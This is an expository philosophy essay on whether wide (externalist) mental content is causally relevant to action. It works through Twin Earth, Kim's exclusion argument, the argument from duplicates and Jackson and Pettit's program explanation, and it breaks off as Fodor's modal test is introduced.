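# Program Explanation and Proportionality as Defenses of the Causal Relevance of Wide Content

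## Wide content and two arguments that it does no causal work

Philosophers call what a belief or desire represents its *content*. For example, the content of the belief that the shop is shut is that the shop is shut. Externalists hold that some content is *wide* (or "broad"), meaning that it depends on the thinker's surroundings and history as well as on the thinker's internal state. *Narrow* content is determined by the thinker's internal state alone, so two people who are exactly alike internally must share it.

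Externalism makes trouble for ordinary explanations of action. People say that Anna crossed the road because she wanted to get to the post office. Yet her legs moved because certain nerves fired, and those nerves would have fired in the same way if a perfect imitation of the post office had always stood there instead. If internal states alone cause her movements, the wide content of her desire seems to make no difference to what she did. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reply, in their account of *program explanation*, that a property can matter to an effect by ensuring that some other property is there to produce that effect. Stephen Yablo appeals instead to *proportionality*, the requirement that a cause contain enough for its effect and no more than the effect needed.

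### Twin Earth

The standard case for wide content comes from Hilary Putnam. *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam 1975) describes a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in nearly every respect, down to people who speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and seas, which its people call "water", has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from H2O.

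Putnam sets the story in about 1750, before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar, a typical English speaker on Earth, has a counterpart on Twin Earth, and we may suppose that the two are exactly alike in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Yet when Oscar says "water" he is talking about H2O, while his counterpart is talking about XYZ. So a speaker's internal state does not determine what the speaker's words apply to.

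Putnam appeals to how people teach a word like "water" to answer the objection that nobody in 1750 meant anything so specific. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that speakers around here have mostly called "water". It may take generations of investigation to find out which samples are the same liquid. An Englishman of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, though no one then alive could have shown him his mistake.

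All this concerns words. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge carried the point over to beliefs and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* recounts. The step is short. We report what people think by means of a sentence ("Oscar believes that water is wet"), and the meaning of the sentence gives the content of the thought. If the word "water" means different things in the two mouths, then the two men have thoughts with different contents, and beliefs with different contents are different beliefs. The same goes for desires. Oscar wants water; his duplicate wants XYZ, or "twater", as the literature has it. (Human bodies are themselves mostly water, so the two cannot strictly be duplicates. Everyone agrees to ignore this.)

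Wanting water is partly a relation to one's surroundings. Oscar's desire is satisfied only if he gets some H2O. If someone brought a glass of XYZ to Earth and he drank it, it would quench his thirst and leave him content, but he would not have got what he wanted. His desire is for H2O because of his past dealings with it, and those of the people he learned the word from. Similarly, a woman who wants to reach the library in her town and her duplicate in a replica town want to reach different buildings. Desires of this kind are *wide goals*.

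Wide content can also depend on a person's social surroundings. In Burge's best-known example, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, since arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines that the man is internally the same but lives in a community whose doctors also use the word "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. Burge argues that the man's belief in this case is true and is not about arthritis.

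A thought with wide content can still be in the head. Donald Davidson compares such thoughts to sunburn. A patch of red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. In the same way, Oscar's desire can be a state of his brain even though it counts as a desire for water only if there is water in his environment.

Externalism is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* reports a 2009 survey of analytic philosophers in which 51.1% accepted externalism or leaned toward it and 20% endorsed internalism. Many externalists also think that Oscar and his duplicate share a kind of content. On one early suggestion, both men want the colorless, drinkable liquid in front of them. Jerry Fodor proposed something more abstract, a rule that yields a desire for water when the thinker lives on Earth and a desire for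 XYZ when the thinker lives on Twin Earth. Critics doubt that such a rule is content, since it has no truth conditions until one specifies a planet. Narrow content can still be defined clearly enough for present purposes as whatever content duplicates must share.

### Supervenience, realizers and properties that matter

One kind of fact *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. The picture on a screen supervenes on the colors of its pixels, because two screens whose pixels match cannot show different pictures. A content is narrow if having it supervenes on the thinker's intrinsic properties, and wide if it does not.

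Wide content may still supervene on physical facts, provided that these include facts about the thinker's surroundings, such as the lakes, as well as facts about the brain. Jaegwon Kim, whose exclusion argument is discussed below, holds that physically identical creatures could not differ psychologically, in a passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Kim's Supervenience*. Oscar and his duplicate are a counterexample if "physically identical" means identical under the skin, but not if it also covers their surroundings.

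Supervenience allows the same mental state to occur with many different physical states, and most philosophers of mind have thought that this happens. Their usual example is pain. Functionalists take being in pain to consist in being in some state with a certain causal role, that of being caused by tissue damage and leading to moans, attempts at repair, and the belief that one is in pain. In a human being some neural state fills the role. In an octopus it is probably a very different one, and nobody would deny that an alien could be in pain just because its chemistry differed from ours. The lower-level property that fills the role on a given occasion is the *realizer* of the mental property, and a property with many possible realizers is *multiply realizable*. The usual conclusion is that pain is not identical to any of its realizers, because it could not be identical to all of them.

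The arguments about mental causation also assume a distinction between events and their properties. Many philosophers believe that every particular mental event is also a physical event, so that Oscar's feeling a desire at noon is an event in his brain at noon. On that view, the event can readily cause his arm to move, but it remains open which of its properties were relevant to the movement. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the sound has a meaning, but, as Fred Dretske pointed out, the glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and volume, and the meaning is irrelevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives another example, in which Alice's sneeze is both a loud noise and an emission of virus, and Bob catches her cold. The loud noise caused Bob's cold, since the noise and the emission were one event, but its loudness was irrelevant. The worry is that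 wide content is as irrelevant to Oscar's reaching as the loudness is to Bob's cold.

### The exclusion argument

Norman Malcolm argued in 1968 that a physiological explanation of what someone does rules out an explanation by the person's reasons. Kim reopened the question in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1989) with the example of a man climbing a ladder. In that paper and later ones, he developed an argument against the view that mental properties depend on physical properties but are distinct from them. Here is the argument applied to Oscar, who wants something to drink and reaches for a glass.

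1. Some physical property P of what happens in Oscar's brain is causally sufficient for the movement of his arm.
2. The mental property M, wanting something to drink, is distinct from P, although P realizes it on this occasion.
3. If P is causally sufficient for the movement, then no property distinct from P is causally relevant to the movement, unless the movement has two independent sufficient causes.
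4. People's movements do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes.
5. So M is not causally relevant to the movement of Oscar's arm.

Premise 1 has broadly scientific support. Physiologists trace muscle contractions to nerve signals and those signals to earlier brain states, and they have not yet found a gap that only something non-physical could fill. Multiple realizability supports premise 2.

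Premise 3 applies the *exclusion principle*, on which X is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X already guarantee it. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, illustrates the principle's appeal with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. A twelve-year-old boy stands in a cupola at dawn and gives orders to the town, and windows light up, the courthouse clock booms, and the sun rises as he commands. If this really happened, nobody would credit the boy with the booming of the clock, because the turning cogwheel and the swinging clapper had already guaranteed it. But if that is why he has no influence over the clock, he seems to have none over his own pointing finger either, since physical events in his body had already guaranteed its movement.

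The example is a good one, and it also shows where the principle might fail. The boy and the clapper are unrelated, but a desire is closely tied to the brain state that realizes it, and Yablo's reply to the exclusion argument depends on how close that tie is.

To support premise 4, Kim considers what a movement with two sufficient causes would be like. Some events do have two, as when faulty wiring and lightning are each enough to start the same fire, or two assassins each fire a fatal shot. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, reads Kim as tolerating such coincidences and objecting only to a world in which every action involves one. Kim also argues that if a pain and a brain state were each independently sufficient for a limb to jerk, the pain would have moved the limb even without the brain state, by what he calls a telekinetic path. Hardly anyone believes that pains can move limbs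 this way.

Nothing in the exclusion argument is specific to minds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) stresses. Being an earthquake is multiply realizable, and so are most properties that biologists and meteorologists use in explanations. If the argument is sound, these properties are causally irrelevant too. Fodor and Lynne Rudder Baker, among others, find this reassuring, because they think an argument with such a conclusion must have gone wrong somewhere. Kim responds that the interesting question was always *how* higher-level properties could be causally relevant, and that pointing to earthquakes does not answer it.

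### The argument from duplicates

Unlike the exclusion argument, the other argument depends on Twin Earth or a similar case.

1. Oscar wants water, and reaches for the glass of water in front of him.
2. Oscar's duplicate, who has a glass of XYZ in front of him, does not want water.
3. The duplicate's arm moves exactly as Oscar's does, and so would the arm of anyone else who was the same inside and in matching circumstances.
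4. What a person has the power to cause depends only on that person's intrinsic properties.
5. So an internal state that Oscar shares with his duplicate is what matters to the movement, and wanting water in particular is causally irrelevant to it.

Yablo quotes two philosophers in support of premise 4, the general principle. Dretske observes that one can alter or remove a person's extrinsic states, those that depend at least partly on things outside the person, "without ever changing the causal powers of the object or person." Kim asks how facts about an agent that depend on things "spatially and temporally remote" from her could help explain what she is doing now. He thinks the facts that causally explain her pushing a button are surely intrinsic facts about her.

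Dretske also supplied the standard illustration. A coin is a quarter partly because a United States mint produced it. Put it in a vending machine, and the machine responds to its size and weight, and would respond in the same way to a good enough counterfeit. The coin's origin is a real fact about it, and worth twenty-five cents, but it plays no part in the release of the drink. By this analogy, wanting water is like being a quarter. (Dretske did not conclude that content is idle. He held that what a brain state indicates can explain how learning wired it to a movement in the first place, even if its intrinsic properties set off the movement each time.)

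Some philosophers reject premise 3. They point out that Oscar reaches for water while his duplicate reaches for XYZ. Under those descriptions the two men do different things, so it is no surprise that different desires explain what they do. Yablo grants this difference but does not rest his case on it, because both men also reach out, and the argument can be about that instead. This seems right. A defense of wide content that worked only for behavior described in terms of water would leave the movement itself to be explained by internal states, and the worry arose from that movement.

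It is less clear how much premise 3 proves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the duplicate as showing that wide content fails a test for causal relevance, because the reaching still occurs without the desire for water. But the desire could be absent for different reasons. If Oscar had not wanted water just then, it would have been because he had already had a drink or wanted beer, not because he had grown up on another planet, and he would have left the glass alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats it as plainly true that a thinker who had not believed there was water in front of her would not have reached out. Whether the reaching depends on the wide content therefore varies with the alternatives one considers.

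Even so, this dependence is not enough to show that wide content does causal work. When a piece of wax melts near a smoky fire, the heat melts it and the smoke does nothing. Yet the wax would not have melted if there had been no smoke, since there would have been no fire. On Earth, wanting water goes together with a certain kind of internal state, just as smoke goes together with heat. Someone persuaded by premise 4 will say that the internal state does the causal work and that wide content, like the smoke, does none.

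### Why an answer to one argument may not answer the other

Yablo calls the exclusion argument the threat from *below* and the argument from duplicates the threat from *within*. In the exclusion argument, the mental property's rival is its realizer, which is at a lower level of description. In the argument from duplicates, the rival is any internal stand-in for the wide state, such as a brain state or a narrow content, and it need not be at a lower level.

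That possibility makes the two arguments independent. Suppose someone refutes the exclusion argument by showing that a higher-level property can be relevant to a movement even though its realizer suffices for the movement. This would help defenders of wide content, but it would also help defenders of narrow content, because narrow content is a higher-level property too. Two brains could differ in many small ways and still realize the same narrow desire for the colorless, drinkable liquid over there. An opponent of wide content could then repeat the argument from duplicates, with narrow content as the internal state that Oscar and his twin share.

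The independence also holds in the other direction. If externalism is false and all content is narrow, there are no wide goals for the argument from duplicates to apply to. The exclusion argument is unaffected, because narrow content is distinct from the brain states that realize it. If instead physical causes do not suffice for bodily movements, premise 1 of the exclusion argument is false. But if the extra causes are inside the thinker, say in a soul, and the duplicate has a duplicate soul, the difference between water and XYZ will still seem to have no bearing on what either man's arm does.

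Defenders of wide content also cannot use one reply to the exclusion argument that is available for other mental properties. Some philosophers deny premise 2 on the grounds that pain in human beings simply *is* the neural property that fills the role of pain in human beings, and a property cannot exclude itself. Wanting water could not be identical with any property internal to Oscar's brain, because his duplicate has all of Oscar's internal properties and does not want water. For the same reason, Oscar's brain state is at most part of what realizes his wanting water, and the rest of the realizer is in his environment. A defender who says that the desire is nothing over and above the brain state, and so shares in whatever the brain state does, has described only the narrow desire.

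The brain state is enough to move the arm, and Oscar's duplicate would move his arm too. Jackson, Pettit and Yablo dispute neither point, and a defense of wide content should therefore not depend on wide content moving the arm itself. They have to show that wanting water can be causally relevant to the reaching even though internal states produce the reaching, and in a way that the smoke is not relevant to the melting of the wax. They also have to defend this relevance against two competitors, the brain state and the narrow content that Oscar shares with his duplicate.

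## Program explanation: relevance without efficacy

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede to Kim that the properties that produce a bodily movement are physical properties at some low level, and that a desire does not help produce the movement. They disagree with him only in holding that a property can be causally relevant to an effect without helping to produce it. They first used this idea in 1988 to defend explanations that appeal to wide content, and in *Program Explanation* (1990) they developed it into a general account of explanation outside basic physics.

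### Four assumptions that leave only physics

For Jackson and Pettit, a property is *causally efficacious* when an effect occurs at least partly in virtue of it, meaning that an instance of the property helps to produce the effect because it is an instance of that property. When a soprano's note breaks a glass, the note's pitch is efficacious but its meaning is not. Jackson and Pettit start from four assumptions about efficacy, relevance and explanation.

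1. A causal explanation directs us to a causally relevant property of whatever it cites as the cause.
2. A property can be causally relevant to an effect by being efficacious in producing it.
3. A property F is not efficacious in producing an effect if there is a distinct property G that meets three conditions together: (a) F is efficacious only if G is; (b) the instance of F does not help to produce the instance of G, as an earlier link in a chain would; and (c) the instance of F does not combine with the instance of G to produce the effect, as a partner would.
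4. A property can be causally relevant to an effect only by being efficacious in producing it.

Suppose water boiling in a sealed flask cracks the glass. The obvious explanation is the water's temperature. But the glass cracked when particular molecules hit it with enough momentum to break its bonds. Let F be the water's temperature and G the momentum of those molecules. The temperature could not have been efficacious unless the momentum was. The temperature did not first cause the momentum, which then cracked the flask, because the water's having that temperature is a matter of how energetically its molecules are moving. Nor did the temperature combine with the momentum to crack the flask. So by assumption 3, the temperature was not efficacious.

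A square peg 10 centimeters wide, and so about 14 centimeters from corner to corner, will not go into a round hole 10 centimeters across. The natural explanation is that the peg is square and the hole is round. But on any particular attempt, the solid material where the peg's corners meet the board resists the push. Squareness is related to the impenetrability of that material much as the temperature is related to the momentum of the molecules, so it is not efficacious either.

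The argument does not stop at molecules, since a molecule's momentum depends on what its constituents are doing. It leaves only the properties of the most basic physics as efficacious. If efficacy is also required for relevance, as it is under assumption 4, then only basic physics gives causal explanations, and chemists and physiologists have never given one. If physics had no most basic level, nothing would be efficacious at all. Jackson and Pettit do not want their account to depend on whether there is such a level. Demeter (2002) reports in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* that they allow people to draw the distinction relative to the explanation they are giving, so that mental properties can count as efficacious in relation to social ones and neurological properties in relation to mental ones.

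Since chemists and physiologists plainly give causal explanations, at least one of the assumptions must be false. Jackson and Pettit keep the strict conditions on efficacy and reject assumption 4. They must then explain how a property can be causally relevant without being efficacious.

### How a property programs for an effect

The temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecules or other would strike the glass hard enough to crack it. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature *programs* for the cracking. They take the word from computing, where a program can ensure that a machine will print the sum of two numbers, although only the electrical events in the circuits cause it to print.

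Pettit gave a fuller definition in his book *The Common Mind* (1993), which Macdonald and Macdonald (2007), in *Beyond Program Explanation*, quote and criticize. A higher-level property programs for an effect of a certain type when three things are true:

1. Any instance of the property non-causally brings with it certain lower-level properties, "maybe these, maybe those".
2. These lower-level properties, or at least most of them, generally produce an effect of that type in the circumstances.
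3. The lower-level properties present on this occasion do in fact produce the effect.

The peg example fits the definition well. The peg's squareness guarantees, by geometry, that some part of it will overlap the board however it is turned. Solid matter wherever they overlap would stop the peg, and this time the matter at certain corners did.

Even within physics, some explanations cite programming properties. A piece of uranium gives off radiation because some of its atoms are decaying. The decay of particular atoms produces the radiation. The fact that *some* atoms are decaying is not an additional cause, but it ensures that there are particular atoms whose decay produces radiation. This programming property is merely less specific than the property that produces the radiation, not at a higher level in the way that psychology is at a higher level than neurology.

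The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups program explanation with several other "compatibilist" accounts of mental causation, including Yablo's. Each account gives a sufficient condition for causal relevance. A property can meet the condition without being causally efficacious, and two properties can both meet it without competing.

The Macdonalds object to Pettit's word "non-causally". They argue that if an instance of a desire and an instance of a brain property are two separate things, the natural way for one to ensure that the other occurs is by causing it. Pettit, they say, has given no reason to think otherwise except that a non-causal connection would be convenient for him. They prefer to say that there is only one instance, which is an instance of both the mental and the physical property, so the mental instance is as efficacious as the physical one.

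Jackson and Pettit's examples partly answer this. A peg's being square ensures that it has corners, but nobody thinks it causes them. The Macdonalds rightly point out that neither the peg nor the flask is a case of realization, since the momentum of a few molecules does not realize the temperature of a whole flask of water, and they set both examples aside for that reason. But the examples still show that one thing can ensure another without causing it. It would be odd if this were possible for pegs but not for a property and its realizer, which are more closely connected.

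Fragility is an exception among these examples. When a fragile glass breaks, its molecular structure causes the breaking, and its fragility ensures that it has some structure of the right sort, just as with the peg. But being fragile is just having some property that makes a thing break when struck. Fragile things therefore tend to break by definition, whereas squareness leads to getting stuck because of how solid bodies behave, which a child can discover with a set of blocks. Saying that the glass broke because it was fragile is close to saying, like Molière's doctor, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The explanation does attribute the breaking to the glass rather than to an extraordinary blow, but it identifies the efficacious property only as whatever led to the breaking. Jackson himself had argued in 1982, with Elizabeth Prior and Robert Pargetter, that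 dispositions like fragility are causally impotent.

### What a process explanation leaves out

Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites efficacious properties a *process explanation*, and one that cites a programming property a *program explanation*. They hold that each can give information that the other does not.

A physicist who has identified the molecules that cracked the flask knows in full detail how the cracking came about. But she may not know that if those molecules had collided with others and slowed down, different ones would have cracked the flask a moment later. A cook who knows only that the water was boiling in a sealed container does know this, or something near it. The cook has *modal* information, which is information about what would have happened in a range of possible situations, including the actual one. The cook also knows to leave the lid loose next time,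 which the history of a few molecules does not suggest.

In a later paper, *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992), Jackson and Pettit use this point to argue against the assumption that a finer-grained explanation is always better, other things being equal. They mention the social theorist Jon Elster when discussing this assumption. If they are right about the flask, other things are not equal, because an explanation in terms of molecules gives more information about the actual process but less about the alternatives to it.

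Program explanations do more than make up for our ignorance, because they identify a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs a thermometer to find it. Someone who knew all the laws of physics, and could calculate what every possible arrangement of the molecules would do, could work out that nearly all arrangements with that much energy crack the flask without being told the temperature. But that person would have gone through the alternatives as well as the actual process, and would have found that the arrangements that crack the flask are, near enough, the ones in which the water is that hot. Pettit accordingly presents the program model as an account of how higher-level and lower-level causes are objectively related, not of how people come to know about them.

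### Testing for relevance

Whether one property ensures another is not always obvious. In *Causation in the Philosophy of Mind* (1990), Jackson and Pettit propose an easier test to apply, which they call *invariance of effect under variation of realization*. By this test, a higher-level property is causally relevant to an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the property been realized differently.

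Their best example is a man who is electrocuted when his metal ladder touches a power line. The ladder's conductivity was relevant to his death. A metal conducts electricity because some of its electrons are free to move through it. These free electrons also make the metal opaque. So the ladder's conductivity and opacity have the same basis, and that basis was efficacious in killing the man. Yet nobody would say he died because his ladder was opaque.

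The test explains the difference. If the ladder had still been conductive but something else had made it so, such as carbon fiber or wood soaked in salt water, the man would still have died. If it had still been opaque but something else had made it so, he might well have lived, since most opaque things do not conduct electricity. On a ladder of dry painted wood, for example, he would have lived.

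The Macdonalds propose to make mental properties efficacious by identifying their instances with instances of physical properties. The ladder's opacity could acquire efficacy in the same way, by sharing an instance with the arrangement of its electrons. Pettit makes a similar complaint in a passage the Macdonalds quote, saying that their proposal would make the belief that p relevant "in virtue of a property other than that of being the belief that p". The Macdonalds agree that efficacy in their sense is not enough for relevance, and they look for a further condition. Jackson and Pettit think that programming is enough for relevance, even without higher-level efficacy.

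Two more of their examples do not involve dispositions. In the first, an elevator has a safety device that holds it in place if more than ten people enter. Eleven people get in, and it does not move. These particular people held it there, but it would have stayed put whoever they had been, so the property of containing more than ten people is relevant. In the second, a conductor is annoyed during a concert because somebody coughs. Fred's cough produced the annoyance, but the conductor would have been just as annoyed if anyone else had coughed. The fact that *someone* coughed is therefore relevant to his mood, and explaining his annoyance by saying that Fred coughed would be misleading and unfair to Fred.

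### Supervenience is not enough

A property can supervene on an efficacious property without being causally relevant itself. The ladder's opacity supervenes on the arrangement of its electrons, which is efficacious, but the opacity is irrelevant to the effect in that example. So the causal relevance of mental properties does not follow merely from their supervenience on physical ones.

A weighing machine makes the difficulty clearer. When a woman who weighs 70 kilograms steps on the machine, her weighing 70 kilograms causes the pointer to move to 70. Weighing more than 50 kilograms supervenes on that cause, since she cannot weigh 70 kilograms without weighing more than 50. But it is not relevant to the pointer's stopping at 70, because most ways of weighing more than 50 kilograms would have sent the pointer somewhere else. If the machine also rings a bell for anyone over 50 kilograms, weighing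 more than 50 is relevant to the ringing. Whether a supervening property is relevant therefore depends on the effect in question, and the test for invariance reflects this.

Kim called his own early account of mental causation *supervenient causation*. As Demeter defines it, one thing's having property F is a supervenient cause of another thing's having property F\* just in case F supervenes on some property G of the first thing, F\* supervenes on some property G\* of the second, and there is an objective causal connection between G and G\*. Pain, for example, is a supervenient cause of wincing because it supervenes on a neural state that causes the muscle contractions on which the wincing supervenes. The definition places no condition on what would have happened if something else had realized the pain. The opacity of the ladder therefore counts as a supervenient cause of the man's death,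 because it supervenes on a property that caused the changes in his body on which his death supervenes.

In 1998 Kim wrote that program explanation "does not substantially differ" from supervenient causation, and Jackson said much the same that year. As Demeter understands Kim, higher-level properties do no real causal work on either account and at most provide information about the properties that do. Demeter argues that Kim and Jackson were mistaken, for two reasons. First, Kim's account needs a bottom level of physics, because if every level depended on a lower one, all causation would be supervenient, with no genuine causation for it to rest on. Program explanation works with or without a bottom level. Second, Kim takes a thing's higher-level properties to supervene on the properties of its parts. This leaves no room for wide content, which also depends on the thing's surroundings, and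 wide content was the problem that Jackson and Pettit set out to solve.

The second reason matters more here. A supporter of Kim could try to answer it by letting G include facts about the environment, but the ladder example would still be a problem. Unlike Kim, Jackson and Pettit have a principled way to exclude the ladder's opacity.

### Is invariance necessary?

Sven Walter argued in 2005 that passing the invariance test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a property to be causally relevant. He also argued that no other way of spelling out program explanation rescues mental properties from Kim's exclusion argument. Cases that seem to support each half of his claim about the test are not hard to find.

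A man drives home drunk and hits a lamp post. His being drunk was surely relevant to the crash. But there are countless ways of being exactly as drunk as he was, with small differences in the state of his nerves and muscles, and in most of them he gets home unharmed. Pettit allows a programming property to make its effect merely probable, but being that drunk did not make the crash probable. One could reply that being drunk programs only for a *higher chance* of a crash, or look for a narrower property that did make the crash likely, such as not seeing the bend. Both replies are reasonable, but neither preserves the explanation the police would offer, that he crashed because he was drunk.

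So invariance is probably not necessary for relevance. This is only a limited problem for Jackson and Pettit, because to defend the relevance of mental properties they need just one way for a property to be relevant without being efficacious, even if there are others.

A related difficulty is that the test, taken strictly, covers every possible realization, and their own examples then fail it. Some arrangements of the molecules in the flask have the right total energy but keep all the fastest molecules in the middle, away from the glass. Eleven infants would not weigh enough to hold the elevator if its safety device works by weight. The conductor might have forgiven a cough from his small daughter.

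Pettit's definition requires only that "at least most" of the lower-level properties generally produce the effect. This is sufficient for the flask, because physicists have a standard way of measuring what proportion of the arrangements are of a given kind, and the exceptions are a vanishingly small proportion. There is no such measure for coughs, so if we count every possible person who might have coughed, we cannot tell whether most of them would have annoyed the conductor.

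A more relaxed view could draw on Woodward (2000), who observes that a generalization in the special sciences can be invariant within a certain domain despite having exceptions outside it, and that invariance comes in degrees. If relevance works the same way, then the elevator's containing more than ten people is highly relevant to its staying put in an office building and less relevant in a nursery. That seems sensible. But there may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether a property is relevant until someone specifies the domain, and people who disagree about a contested property may also disagree about the domain.

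The choice of range can also admit irrelevant properties. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, imagines that Jagbir smiles at Jake and Jake smiles back. Jagbir also has the odd property of smiling-or-climbing-Everest. Beebee uses it to show that *counterfactual dependence* (the effect would not have occurred without the property) is too easily satisfied. If Jagbir had lacked the odd property, she would not have smiled, and then Jake would not have smiled either. So his smile depends on the odd property as much as on the ordinary one. Invariance does better at first, because if Jagbir had been climbing Everest, she would have had the odd property but Jake would not have smiled back. But this works only if the range includes her climbing Everest. If we confine the range to things that might easily have happened that afternoon, as we did to keep infants out of the elevator,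 it excludes that case, and smiling-or-climbing-Everest passes the test.

### Is it sufficient?

In a discussion of older theories of explanation, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon made famous the example of a man who takes contraceptive pills every day and does not become pregnant. His taking the pills is irrelevant, because the effect was guaranteed anyway. Yet the effect is invariant under every variation in how his pill-taking is realized, since he will not become pregnant whichever brand he takes and whatever is in it.

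Pettit's definition answers this objection because it requires the lower-level properties present on the occasion to actually produce the effect. The hormones in the pills did not prevent pregnancy, because pregnancy was never possible. In a woman they might have prevented it, and then her taking the pills would have programmed for the result. The case therefore refutes the claim that invariance alone is sufficient, but not the claim that invariance and actual production are sufficient together.

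Other cases are harder to exclude in this way. Beebee discusses "causally loaded" properties, such as being a likely cause of the seminar next door. Any realization of that property will tend to bring about the seminar, and one of them did. But if we counted the property itself as relevant to the seminar, we would be counting the real causes twice. In another of her examples, her cat, Fang, is standing on her keyboard. Call something a *letter-maker* if it is in a state that typically results from her presence at the computer and typically makes a letter appear on the screen. Fang is a letter-maker, and a "k" has appeared, but the relevant factor was his paw on the key rather than his being a letter-maker.

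These properties are like fragility, and Jackson and Pettit can set them aside for the same reason, which is that each property's definition already includes the effect it is supposed to explain. But functionalists define mental properties in this way too. If pain is by definition a state that typically leads to wincing, then explaining a wince by pain looks like explaining the "k" by the letter-maker. Beebee concludes that functionalists should accept that mental properties are causally irrelevant. She does not think this is a disaster, because such properties can still be useful in practice and can figure in explanations that are not redundant.

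The difference between this conclusion and Jackson and Pettit's is partly verbal, since they already agree that mental properties are not efficacious. But there is a real question about how many explanations are affected. Conductivity is also a disposition, but its definition mentions the passage of electric current, not the death of someone on a ladder. Learning that the ladder was conductive tells us something about why the man died, whereas learning that he was standing on something lethal would not. Similarly, no one would define a desire to get to the post office by its tendency to make people cross that particular road. The closer an effect is to the definition of a mental property, the less the property explains it, and pain and wincing are among the closest such pairs.

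A simpler counterexample does not depend on definitions. Suppose that all eleven people in the elevator are wearing hats, so that the elevator has the property of containing more than ten people in hats. However this property is realized, there will be more than ten people in the elevator, and the elevator will not move. The people who realize it in this case actually hold the elevator in place. The property therefore meets every condition in Pettit's definition, even though the hats are irrelevant to why the elevator does not move.

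Jackson and Pettit could reply that the property with the hats passes only because it includes another property, containing more than ten people, which programs for the effect on its own. This is surely correct, but it relies on a further requirement, that a relevant property should contain nothing superfluous. Their test cannot impose this requirement because it varies the realizers of a property while holding the property itself fixed, so it never covers the case in which the people take off their hats. Yablo's proportionality requirement does rule out superfluous detail, and an opponent of wide content will say that the connection between Oscar's desire and H2O is exactly this kind of detail.

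## How a wide goal can program for an action

In *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988), Jackson and Pettit introduced program explanation to defend explanations such as "Anna crossed the road because she wanted to get to the post office." As with Oscar's desire for water, Anna's brain state is only part of the base on which her desire supervenes. The rest of the base is the building and her history with it, which did not move her legs.

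The boiling water in the sealed flask does not raise this difficulty, because everything that fixes the water's temperature is inside the flask, next to the glass that cracks. Jackson and Pettit need a further argument to show that a property can program for an effect even when part of its base has no influence on the effect. They use an example from physics.

### Two electrons

Two electrons are thousands of miles apart. A force acts on each of them, and although the forces have different sources, they happen to be equally strong. An electron of mass *m* under a force *F* accelerates at the rate *F/m*, and all electrons have the same mass. So the electrons accelerate at the same rate. (They also repel each other, but at that distance the effect is far too small to matter.)

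Suppose two electrons accelerate at the same rate. The natural explanation is that the forces on them are equal, but this equality does not itself make either electron accelerate. The first would have accelerated at the same rate if no force had acted on the second, or if the second had never existed.

In the terms of Jackson and Pettit's later papers, the equality of the forces programs for the equality of the accelerations. If both forces had been twice as strong, both accelerations would have doubled and still been equal. The equality of the forces ensures that some pair of forces will produce equal accelerations, and the actual pair produced them. That equality does not program for the first electron's actual rate of acceleration, because the forces could have been equal but weaker.

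So a relation can be relevant to an effect that is itself a relation. Similarly, a defender of wide content can say that a desire's relation to its object, though it does not help to produce the resulting movement, may be relevant to how that movement is related to the object.

### Reaching for a cup of coffee

Suppose Anna is sitting at a table with a cup of coffee a foot to her right. She wants the coffee and sees where the cup is. Light from the cup falls on the left half of each retina, cells in her visual cortex respond, signals go to the muscles of her shoulder and arm, and her hand moves to the right and closes on the handle.

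If the cup had been a foot to her left, her brain state and the movement of her arm would both have been different, but her hand would still have moved toward the cup.

This example fits Pettit's definition of programming. The higher-level property is wanting that cup of coffee and seeing where it is. The desire alone would not be enough, since Anna would not reach for a cup she had not noticed. At least in normal circumstances, Anna cannot have this property without being in some brain state that sends her hand toward the cup, and the brain state she was actually in did so. The cup and her history with it help determine which brain states count as seeing where the cup is, but they do not move her arm. For example, when the cup is on the right, a brain state of the kind that cups on the left produce does not count as seeing where it is.

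For an effect described in this way, the wide property ensures more than the brain state does. Suppose Anna puts on prism glasses, which make things look further to the right than they are. A cup straight ahead might then put her in the brain state that a cup on her right would normally produce. Her hand would go to the right and miss. The brain state guarantees a movement to the right but not a movement toward the cup.

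If we describe the effect as a movement of Anna's hand a foot to the right, the result is reversed. Her brain state ensures that movement wherever the cup is, but wanting the cup and seeing where it is does not, since her hand would have moved left if the cup had been on her left.

A defender could make the wide property more specific, so that it consists in wanting that cup and seeing that it is a foot to the right. This property ensures the movement to the right and passes the test of invariance under variation of realization, but the elevator's property of containing more than ten people in hats passed that test too. Anna's duplicate, who sits in front of a replica cup, also moves her hand to the right, so whatever makes Anna's state about one cup rather than the other seems as superfluous to the movement as the hats were to the elevator's staying put.

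Program explanation therefore defends wide content well for effects we describe by their relation to things in the world, but poorly for bodily movements. Jackson and Pettit can point out that we mostly want to explain the relational effects. Someone who asks why Anna is at the post office does not want to know how her legs moved. This is a good reply, but it does not fully answer the argument from duplicates, which was about the movement that Oscar and his duplicate share.

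### Fodor's test for conceptual connections

Fodor thought that defenses of this kind were too easy. If we describe people's actions by mentioning what they want, then people who want different things will of course do different things. In *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content* (1991), he proposed a test to exclude differences that result only from how we describe causes and effects.

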